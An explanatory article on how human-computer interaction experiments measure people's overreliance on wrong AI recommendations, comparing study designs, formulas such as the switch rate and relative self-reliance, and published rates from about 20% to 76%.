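# How often people accept wrong AI recommendations in human-computer interaction experiments

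## What happens in an experiment on overreliance?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means accepting an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers in human-computer interaction give people a series of decisions to make, each with an AI recommendation, and make sure that some of the recommendations are wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person's final decision agrees with. Rejecting a correct recommendation is the opposite mistake, called underreliance.

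Most participants are members of the public who do the experiment on a web page for a few dollars, and few are professionals such as doctors, judges or pilots. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found that 20 used lay people or crowdworkers. The experiments had about 309 participants on average.

### A session from recruitment to payment

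Researchers usually recruit participants on a crowdworking platform, a website where people sign up for short paid jobs. Amazon Mechanical Turk lists jobs of many kinds, while Prolific mainly serves researchers who need participants. The researcher posts a description of the study, the pay and the conditions for taking part, and anyone who qualifies can start at once.

For example, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 260 adults living in the United States. After a consent form and instructions, participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to reduce the carbohydrates in each one. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with few carbohydrates but a similar flavour from another list of about ten. In most versions of the task, an AI suggested which ingredient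 to remove and what to replace it with.

Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks of 13, usually with a different version of the interface for each. The first question in each block was practice, and the researchers discarded the answer. The AI was wrong on six of the remaining 24 questions, three in each block. A questionnaire after each block covered trust in the AI and the difficulty of the task. Participants also filled in a short Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The session took 15 minutes on average. Participants earned $2.50, and the best performer in each of the three recruitment batches earned another $3.

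Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per interface, so one person's overreliance rate on an interface can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. A published rate of, say, 50% is an average across participants and shows little about any one of them. Careless answers are a common concern with crowdworkers, and before the analysis Buçinca and colleagues dropped 49 people who, on more than 55% of the questions, had removed an ingredient that was not on the plate. Another 12 had seen only designs that the paper does not report, which left 199.

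Other experiments do more to check that participants understand the task and read the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), participants took a ten-question test on the task and the AI's output, and had to correct their answers until all ten were right. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features that the AI had highlighted in each case, which made it harder to skip reading the advice.

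Most experiments pay participants a base amount, and many add a bonus, usually for performance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Of these, 83 mentioned base pay, 52 a bonus and 47 both. One team paid $1 for finishing and $5 more to anyone above 65% accuracy. Another added 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Researchers mostly set these amounts by rule of thumb and give no reason for them. Kaur and colleagues worry that money, rather than the apparent stakes of the decision, becomes the participant's main motive. The worry is fair, because a careless answer in an experiment about bail sends nobody to jail and costs the participant a few cents at most.

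### Advice beside the case, or after a first answer

In some sessions, the advice is on the screen with the case, which is called concurrent advice. In others, the advice is sequential, appearing only after the person has recorded a first answer, which they may then keep or change.

*More Isn't Always Better* describes a typical sequential trial. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction, with an explanation in ordinary language, before predicting and rating their confidence again.

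A person who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have followed it or may have made the same mistake alone. With concurrent advice, the researcher cannot tell which happened for a given person and case. When the advice is sequential, the researcher also has the person's first answer, and can take only the cases where that answer differed from the wrong recommendation and calculate the share in which the person then switched to it. This share is the switch rate on wrong advice.

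But asking for a first answer also changes what people do. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who had to enter a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised what they had entered. They took about as long as the others. Nineteen specialists at one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found that people accepted wrong advice less often when they had to answer first, while a previous study by Fogliato and other colleagues detected no difference.

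Asking for a first answer therefore helps measure reliance, but it may also change it. Buçinca and colleagues used it as a treatment, as one of their three forms of cognitive forcing, which are designs that make people think about a case before they can accept the advice. Five years later, Raees and Papangelis still list cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence on reliance.

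Of the 22 experiments in that 2026 review, 20 used sequential advice and 4 used concurrent advice; some used both. These proportions probably overstate how common the sequential design is in the field, because Raees and Papangelis included only experiments with objective measures of *appropriate* reliance, and several popular measures require a first answer.

### Simulated AI, real models and people with no advice

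Buçinca and colleagues scripted the meal suggestions instead of using a real AI because they wanted to control the type of error and how often it occurred. Researchers call this method simulated AI, or "Wizard of Oz" after the man behind the curtain. Every wrong suggestion left in the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and proposed replacing the one with the second most, which was a low-carbohydrate food.

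Simulating the AI takes little effort and gives researchers exact control over its errors. They can fix the accuracy at 75%, place the errors on chosen questions and give every participant the same ones. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of the field's experiments, that model behaviour is complicated and that results may not carry over to real systems if the simulation does not resemble that behaviour. Real models have since remained more common, at least in the 2026 review, where 15 experiments used a real model and 7 simulated one.

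A researcher who uses a real model is limited to the mistakes the model makes. These may be few, and they may fall on cases that people also find hard. Fogliato and colleagues used a working diagnostic tool, an average of eight neural networks that the radiologists' employer was considering for deployment. They deliberately picked more of the X-rays on which expert radiologists had disagreed, to make the task harder and any influence of the AI easier to detect. An experiment can therefore use a real model and have an unnaturally large share of difficult cases.

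Many experiments include a control group that does the same cases without AI. Its performance is the unaided baseline. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient to remove on only 49% of the questions where the AI would have been wrong. A researcher who saw only the advised group could easily attribute all of its errors to the AI, even though people often get these questions wrong without bad advice.

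### Why lay people plan meals and predict arrests

Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition because judges and clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, and because anyone can try to assess a meal. The survey by Lai and colleagues lists dozens of other tasks. Participants have guessed whether a defendant will commit another offence, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and whether a hotel review is fake. In some experiments they recommended medicines for imaginary aliens, a task for which no one has prior knowledge.

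Convenience, as well as the cost of experts, affects which tasks researchers choose. Lai and colleagues observe that researchers often pick a task because a public dataset exists for it, which helps explain why predicting reoffending is a popular task. The dataset supplies the correct answers, which researchers need to identify wrong recommendations.

The choice of task can affect the result. People do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and Lai and colleagues point out that people may rely more on the AI from the start when they find a task hard. A high overreliance rate on such a task may partly reflect that participants had no better basis for deciding. Lai and colleagues also noted in their 2021 survey that experts seldom took part, even when the task called for expertise. Little had changed by 2026. Raees and Papangelis found that, besides the 20 experiments with lay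 participants, about 45% used tasks unrelated to what the participants knew.

### Cockpits, advisers and explanations

In the 1990s, before current AI systems existed, psychologists studied what happened when pilots worked with computers that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpits", which have screens in place of dials, through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

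Overreliance leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error when they fail to act because the aid gave no warning.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the clearest demonstrations of both. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The report is undated, but in March 2000 Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* described what seems to be the same experiment as recent.

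Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six that called for action. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never did. Yet all of the students with the aid remembered that the instruments were always accurate, and on average they thought the aid less reliable than it was, estimating that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were. Over the whole session, students still did better with the aid, giving 88.67 correct responses per 100 events against 83.68 without it.

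The participants were students earning course credit, and they were playing a joystick game, so the results may not apply to professionals on a flight deck. But later simulator experiments with professionals found similar results for missed events. In a 2001 experiment, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an alerting system than without it. In a 2005 experiment, air-traffic controllers missed conflicts between aircraft more often when a detection aid failed than when they had worked by hand throughout.

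The sequential trial came from a separate line of psychology research. Since the 1990s, researchers had studied how a "judge", who makes the decision, uses the opinion of an "adviser", who was usually another person. They usually found that judges gave too much weight to their own first opinion. Psychologists studying automation bias, however, kept finding that people took too much advice from machines. Researchers who ran experiments with AI advice inherited both expectations.

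Computer scientists became interested in overreliance through explainable AI, the effort to make a model display reasons along with its output. From around 2019, many of them hoped that explanations would let people catch a model's mistakes. A person would reject a recommendation if the reasons looked faulty, and the person and the model together would do better than either alone. To test this, researchers had to show people wrong recommendations and count how many accepted them, so overreliance became a standard measure.

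The newer experiments kept only part of what the cockpit researchers had measured. A recommendation normally comes with every case, so participants have no chance to miss something because no alarm went off, and the overreliance rate measures almost entirely commission errors. The study by Fogliato and colleagues is one partial exception. Its radiologists worked with a tool that flagged only some findings, so a missing flag could lead them to overlook something. Most lay experiments also lack the infallible gauges of Skitka's simulator. Participants have to judge the meal or the defendant directly, and may have no reliable way to discover that the advice is wrong.

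Engineers who assess the safety of plants and aircraft measure such mistakes by human error probability, which is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities for that error. Skitka's averages give probabilities of about 0.65 for following a wrong directive and 0.41 for missing an event the aid didn't announce, compared with 0.03 for missing the same event without the aid. A safety analyst would want such a number for a person who acts on AI advice because that person is often the last check on the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A person who accepts 65% of its wrong recommendations would let through about 65 errors in every 100,000 cases, compared with 5 for a person who accepts 5%. That difference could change the analyst's verdict on whether the system is safe to run.

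## How is an overreliance rate calculated?

Some researchers calculate overreliance by counting the final decisions that agree with a wrong AI. Others count only the people who changed their minds, and still others count everyone who gave a wrong answer. The same set of answers can yield a rate of 44% or 20%, depending on the formula.

### One hundred wrong recommendations

Suppose people decide 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI recommends the wrong one every time. Each person records a first answer before seeing the advice. In 30 cases, the first answer matches the AI's wrong answer. In the other 70, the person first disagrees with the AI, but switches to its answer in 14 of them.

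The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, so everyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is right at first. It also assumes that nobody who first makes the same mistake as the AI later corrects it. Finally, it assumes that recording a first answer does not affect anyone's decision, so the first answers show what people would have done without AI. The last assumption is the weakest, because the radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues agreed with their tool less often when they had to commit to an answer first.

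The final decision agrees with the AI in 30 + 14 = 44 cases, which gives the overreliance rate:

*overreliance rate = final decisions that agree with a wrong recommendation ÷ all wrong recommendations = 44 ÷ 100 = 44%*

This is how often the AI's mistake becomes the person's decision. The switch rate leaves out the 30 people who would have made the mistake anyway:

*switch rate on wrong advice = switches to a wrong recommendation ÷ first answers that differ from a wrong recommendation = 14 ÷ 70 = 20%*

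Many papers report a "switch fraction". *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. A high switch fraction is desirable if the AI is usually right, so this measure cannot replace the switch rate on wrong advice.

Some researchers count every wrong final answer, whether or not it matches the AI's:

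*error rate on wrong advice = wrong final decisions ÷ all wrong recommendations = 44 ÷ 100 = 44%*

When a task has two options, the overreliance rate equals people's error rate on trials where the AI is wrong, because the only way to be wrong is to agree with the AI. Papers often report accuracy on these trials instead, so an accuracy of 56% means an overreliance rate of 44%. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) lists five earlier experiments on explanations, of which two measured accuracy and three measured how much of the advice people followed.

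Finally, a researcher can ask how much harm the advice did:

*excess error = error rate on wrong advice − error rate of unaided people on the same cases = 44% − 30% = 14 percentage points*

The advice has added 14 errors. Excess error can also be negative, for instance if a strange recommendation makes people look at the case more carefully. The 44% is the figure to use when estimating how many of the AI's mistakes will get past a human checker, but deciding whether to show people the advice at all requires the 14 points and the number of errors that correct advice prevents.

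### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues objected to measuring agreement because it includes people who had already reached the same answer as the AI. They also saw an ethical difference between a person whose mistake was caused by the AI's advice and one who could not have solved the case alone. They therefore dropped every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice, and calculated two rates from the rest.

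*relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the person stayed right ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong*

In the example, this rate is 56 ÷ 70 = 80%. It is how often people keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. With two options, it equals 100% minus the switch rate on wrong advice.

*relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong at first, the AI was right and the person ended up right ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right*

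This rate measures how often people accept a correction they need. It cannot be calculated from the 100 cases, because the AI is wrong in all of them. A low value means a lot of underreliance. Schemmer and colleagues report the two rates as a pair. The ideal is 100% on both, but they expect nobody to reach it.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the two measures on 199 people recruited through Prolific, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a text classifier that was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. The researchers took the self-reliance figure to mean that participants could largely recognise wrong advice.

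People kept a correct answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they switched 28.1% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched 29.6% of the time. They mostly stuck to their first answer, about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, so the 71.9% figure is too generous as a measure of how well they spotted wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) offers a quick check for this, which divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A result of 1 means that people follow both equally often, and the result for this group is about 1.05.

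Another group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Its relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, though the difference was borderline significant. Its relative self-reliance, at 69.5%, was not significantly different. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) lends some support to the self-reliance result, since people in that study correctly overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%).

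### More than two answers

With four possible answers, a person can disagree with a wrong AI and still be wrong. In a four-answer version of the same 100-case example, 30 people still start with the AI's answer and 70 do not, but only 50 of the 70 are right at first. The other 20 pick a different wrong answer. They may be less sure of themselves, so in this example nine of them switch to the AI's answer, compared with five of the 50 who were right.

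There are still 14 switches, but nine of them replace one wrong answer with another, so they don't add errors. Eleven people keep their own wrong answer, which brings total errors to 55. Without advice there would have been 50.

| Measure on wrong advice | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | 44% | 44% |
| Switch rate | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate | 44% | 55% |
| Unaided error rate | 30% | 50% |
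| Excess error | 14 points | 5 points |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 90% |

Even the last row depends on which definition a paper uses. Schemmer and colleagues include only people who were right at first, which gives 45 ÷ 50 = 90%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses the same name for a measure that also credits people who reject wrong advice in favour of their own wrong answer, which gives 56 ÷ 70 = 80%.

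Tasks with numerical answers need a different measure, because people often move their answers part of the way towards the advice. Researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance between the first and final answers divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. No particular weight clearly counts as accepting a wrong recommendation, so the measure can't be converted into an overreliance rate.

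### Agreement by chance

People can agree with the AI without paying attention to it. Someone guessing at random between two options will pick the AI's wrong answer 50% of the time. This falls to 25% with four options, and to about 10% with the roughly ten ingredients in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay people chose between the common cold, influenza and dengue, so a guesser would agree with a wrong AI a third of the time.

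A participant who clicks through at random without reading will choose the AI's wrong answer 50% of the time with two options and 25% of the time with four, so they will look twice as overreliant in the two-option experiment. If the researcher counts all errors instead, the same participant will look more overreliant in the four-option experiment, because a guesser is wrong on 75% of four-option questions and 50% of two-option questions. The number of options also affects the switch rate, because a person who answers at random a second time will choose the AI's answer half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

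An overreliance rate of 44% is thus slightly below what guessing would produce with two options and far above it with four. One possible correction is to subtract the chance rate and divide by the most that the rate could exceed it:

*corrected rate = (observed rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)*

This formula turns 44% into −12% with two options and 25% with four. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) use a formula of the same form to adjust a measure of appropriate reliance for the level they would expect anyway.

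The correction is accurate only if people guess evenly among the options, and they seldom do. Most participants know something about the cases, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. On one four-option question, 60% of unaided people might choose the wrong answer that the AI also recommends, while on another hardly anyone would. Readers cannot tell from the number of options which kind of question an experiment used, so rates from tasks with different numbers of options are not directly comparable, even after the correction. An unaided group that does the same cases gives a much better estimate of how often people would have agreed with the AI's mistakes without its advice.

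### When nobody records a first answer

With concurrent advice, the researcher in the two-option example would see 44 agreements with a wrong AI but could not divide them into 30 and 14.

The usual solution is to compare the advised group with a randomly assigned control group that has no AI. If 30% of the control group choose the answer that the AI would have recommended, the researcher can assume that about 30% of the advised group would have done so too. The rest of the agreement is then the effect of the advice:

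*inferred switch rate = (agreement in the advised group − agreement in the control group) ÷ (1 − agreement in the control group) = (44% − 30%) ÷ 70% = 20%*

In the control group, "agreement" means choosing the same wrong answer as the AI, even though these participants never saw the AI. When there are more than two options, the error rate of unaided people is not enough to measure agreement. In the meal experiment, for example, some of the unaided people who missed the right ingredient will have picked a different wrong one from the AI's suggestion.

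The formula also assumes that wrong advice never turns anyone away from the wrong answer it recommends. Suppose that five of the 30 people who were leaning towards the AI's answer change their minds when they see its reasons, while 19 of the other 70 follow it. Agreement is still 44% (25 + 19 of 100 people), so the formula still gives 20%, although 27% of those who would have disagreed followed the advice. A control group therefore shows only the net effect of the advice, and a researcher cannot use it to identify the people who switched.

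Using a control group has these disadvantages, but asking people for a first answer can change what they do. If the product being studied shows its advice immediately, comparison with a control group may give a more relevant result.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

All of these measures use the correct answer, which the person did not know when deciding, to determine whether that person relied too much on the AI. Suppose an AI is right nine times out of ten on a certain kind of case, and a person who disagrees with it is right the other time. Following the AI is the sensible policy, but it will lead to a mistake one time in ten. An overreliance rate includes that mistake along with careless ones.

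Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition also leads to contradictory conclusions. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet when researchers look at where these human-AI teams lose points, they find that people accepted too many wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should have followed the advice less.

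Their alternative starts with a *reliance level*, the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information, knows how likely the AI and the person each are to be right in such a case, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. A person overrelies if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. This comparison does not depend on whether the AI was right on a particular occasion.

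A person can follow the AI the right number of times and still do badly by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore split the points that people lose into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when following the AI is the better choice.

To illustrate the split, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases in a two-option task. Fifty of the cases share a feature that an attentive person could notice, and the AI is right in 90% of them. It is right in 30% of the other 50. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first 50 cases and ignores it in the rest. A real person follows it in 40 of the first 50 and 20 of the rest.

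| Policy | Times it follows the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 80 |
| Best possible result when following the AI 60 times | 60 | 76 |
| Real person | 60 | 64 |

The real person overrelies by following the AI 60 times instead of 50. Someone who followed it 60 times but chose the cases well could have had 76 correct answers, so following it too often accounts for only 80 − 76 = 4 of the lost points. The other 76 − 64 = 12 come from poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues divide both numbers by 20, the ideal decision-maker's advantage over the better of the two fixed policies, to get a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 0.6.

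The AI is wrong in 40 of these 100 disagreements. The real person accepts 18 of the 40 wrong recommendations, so their switch rate on wrong advice is 45%. The ideal decision-maker accepts five, or 12.5%, and could not do better without more information. For most tasks, the target rate should therefore be above zero, and how far above depends on what people can find out about the case.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. One, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people overrelied on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the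 wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much.

In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering the participants' answers. The third was the earlier 2021 study by Fogliato and other colleagues, where asking for a first answer made no clear difference to the accuracy of predictions of re-arrest. Guo and colleagues found that participants who gave a first answer had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss.

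The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when each case is a different text, because no case repeats often enough to show how likely the AI is to be right on it. The main reanalysis treats the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen them, which sets the standard too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower standard by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. Their framework also requires a first answer for every case and allows only a choice between that answer and the AI's.

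Campagner and colleagues object that this definition of appropriate reliance covers adopting correct advice but not rejecting wrong advice. That is true of the reliance level alone, but not of the framework as a whole, in which a person who accepts wrong advice in recognisable cases incurs a discrimination loss.

Many researchers still draw the inference that Guo and colleagues dispute. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), for example, treat overreliance and underreliance as signs that people cannot distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. The overreliance rate is still a valid measure of how often people accept the AI's mistakes, but it cannot show whether they accepted them because they trusted the AI too much or because they had no way of spotting them.

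### How far researchers agree on a measure

Overreliance has no standard measure yet. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026 take three approaches. Ten use what the review calls the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong recommendation counts as overreliance. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and consider only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. The other two use the "dominance" view that Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which each combination of first answer, advice and final decision has its own name.

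*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) had already compared these views, and noted that the dominance view uses odds ratios where Schemmer and colleagues use proportions. In the two-option example, 30 people shared the AI's mistake from the start, and each view classifies them differently. In the traditional view, they overrelied. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude them. The dominance view classifies them as "detrimental reliance" and uses "detrimental over-reliance" for the 14 who switched.

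Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis included report several measures. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 some form of overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 the switch fraction. Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the field as a whole is probably less uniform.

One review defines overreliance in two ways. Its main text defines it as accepting incorrect advice. A formula in its appendix counts only people who abandoned a correct answer because of the advice, and divides that number by all initial disagreements with the AI, including those in which the AI was right. If most of the advice is correct, an experiment could have a tiny overreliance rate under the appendix formula and a large one under the main text's definition.

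Campagner and colleagues compared 12 measures and rejected four because they measure only agreement with the AI and ignore the answer people gave before seeing its advice. In four medical studies with 330 practitioners, they found agreement as high as 81%. They also calculated an index of how much closer people moved to the AI's answers between their first and final decisions, where zero means no change. The highest value in any of the studies was 0.27, so a good deal of the agreement evidently existed before anyone saw the advice.

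But they also criticize the switch rate and the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, because these use only some of the cases and are therefore less precise, especially for individual participants. If a participant sees three wrong recommendations and their initial answer matches the AI's on two of them, their switch rate can only be 0 or 100%. If it matches on all three, they have no switch rate.

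Campagner and colleagues prefer to divide the number of switches by the total number of recommendations, which would make the result for the original 100 cases 14% instead of 20%. They say other researchers call this the switch fraction, but their own table of earlier measures defines the switch fraction with initial disagreements as the denominator. Anyone comparing switch rates from different papers therefore has to check the denominator. The simplest remedy would be for experimenters to publish the number of cases for each combination of first answer, advice and final decision, so that readers could calculate the rate they need.

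## How often do lay participants accept wrong recommendations?

Published rates run from about 20% to 76%, and much of that range comes from differences in how studies define acceptance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets and found that people who disagreed with wrong advice switched to it in 20% of cases. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, online participants gave a wrong answer to 75.5% of the questions on which the AI was wrong. Unlike the 20% figure, this one includes people who would have made the AI's mistake without help.

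Other recent experiments fall in between. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), participants tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* judged the prices of used cars. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), they discussed quiz questions with a chatbot.

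| Study | Task and participants | Answer options | AI right | Wrong recommendations per person | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2023 | Fake hotel reviews; 199 people in two groups | 2 | 50% | 8 | Switches away from a correct first answer | 28% |
| *AI Knows Best?*, 2025 | Tutoring decisions; Prolific participants | – | – | – | Any wrong answer | 76% |
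| Berger and colleagues, 2026 | Ten tasks; 1,229 people, including 150 clinicians | 2 | 77% | Varies | Switches after disagreeing | 20% |
| Pearson and colleagues, 2026 | Real or synthetic faces; 295 people in two groups | 2 | 50% | 40 | Agreement with wrong advice | 45% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026 | Used-car prices; 240 people in four groups | – | 75% | – | Wrong advice not overridden | 60% |
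| Jones and colleagues, 2026, no feedback | Quiz questions, discussed with a chatbot | 2 | 0% before the scored question | 4 before the scored question | Persuaded on the last question, by a true or false claim | 48% |
| Jones and colleagues, 2026, with feedback | The same | 2 | 0% before the scored question | 4 before the scored question | The same | 21% |

A dash means the detail is not listed. All the rates come from printed numbers, not graphs, but some had to be calculated. The 45% is 17.90 faces out of 40, and the 20%, 28% and 60% are each 100% minus the share of wrong advice that people rejected.

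Studies can use the same term for different measures. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use "over-reliance" for the switch rate on wrong advice, while the tutoring study uses it for any wrong answer. Some experiments also allow a response that fits neither definition, such as declining to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

### Ten datasets reanalysed

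Berger and colleagues compared two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual one, a person receives the AI's recommendation and then decides. In the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen any AI advice either, breaks the tie.

They reused 41,809 decisions on 3,220 cases from studies published between 2019 and 2024, and simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI.

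| Task | Year | Participants | AI right | How the reanalysis established first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 2019 | 80 lay people | 87% | Inferred from a control group |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | 2021 | 92 lay people | 84% | Inferred from a control group |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 2021 | 91 lay people | 84% | Inferred from a control group |
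| Will an offender be rearrested? | 2021 | 271 lay people | 67% | Recorded before the advice |
| Real or deepfake videos | 2022 | 304 lay people | 78% | Recorded before the advice |
| Skin lesions | 2022 | 20 dermatologists | 83% | Recorded before the advice |
| Bowel lesions on video | 2022 | 10 experienced endoscopists | 79% | Taken from an earlier session |
| Bowel lesions on video | 2022 | 11 less experienced endoscopists | 79% | Taken from an earlier session |
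| Melanoma or harmless mole | 2024 | 109 dermatologists | 80% | Taken from an earlier phase |
| True or false news headlines | 2024 | 241 lay people | 52% | Inferred from a control group |

The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. However, it requires a second person to step in on 20 to 49% of cases. The tree's advantage came from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the tree was almost 12 points less accurate than people with advice.

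To find out why people who received advice did worse, Berger and colleagues looked at the third of cases in which a person's own answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. They seem to have mostly kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong.

The rounded percentages in the paper translate into the following numbers for 1,000 typical cases:

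| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 770 | 230 |
| Person agrees with the AI from the start | 560 | 100 |
| Person disagrees, then switches to the AI's answer | 71 | 26 |
| Person disagrees and keeps their own answer | 139 | 104 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 631 (82%) | 126 (55%) |

Participants rejected 139 correct recommendations that would have fixed a mistake, and switched to 26 wrong ones. On these numbers, underreliance did about five times as much harm as switching to wrong advice, although researchers in this field worry mostly about overreliance.

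Berger and colleagues describe the same behaviour with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Like Guo and colleagues, they separate poor discrimination between good and bad advice from a general tendency to accept too much or too little of it. The two measures are

*discrimination = z(34%) − z(20%) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43*

*bias = −½ × [z(34%) + z(20%)] = 0.63*

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The paper calculates these for each dataset separately, but the pooled rates are enough to show the pattern. Discrimination would be zero if people followed right and wrong advice equally often, so 0.43 is better than nothing and still poor. The positive bias means that they were reluctant to accept advice.

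The balance between the two problems differed by task. On the fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following the AI more would have helped a great deal. Guo and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their own reanalysis of this 2019 experiment. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's bias was close to neutral, so they could have gained much only by getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

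### Why 20% and 60% can both be right

In the 1,000 cases above, people switched to only 20% of the wrong recommendations they had disagreed with, yet they ended up agreeing with 55% of all the wrong recommendations. Most of that agreement existed before they saw any advice. The two rates are connected by a formula:

*overreliance rate = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate*

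If half of the participants would have made the AI's mistake alone and 20% of the others switch to the AI's answer, the overreliance rate is 50% + 50% × 20% = 60%, assuming that nobody who starts out agreeing with the AI changes their mind. If 70% would have made the mistake alone and the same share of the others switch, the rate is 76%. An overreliance rate above 60% is therefore no evidence that people often switched to the AI's answer.

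Results from the tie-breakers in the confirmation tree suggest it is realistic that half of people make the AI's mistake unaided. The tie-breakers judged cases where the first person had disagreed with the AI, and they had not seen the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, they still chose the same answer as the AI 53% of the time. An AI is often wrong on the cases that people also find hard.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice were right about 5 percentage points less often than unaided people. This excess error is a direct estimate of the harm from wrong advice. When the AI was right, advised people were right about 5.5 points more often. The AI was right more than three times as often as it was wrong, so its advice improved accuracy on average.

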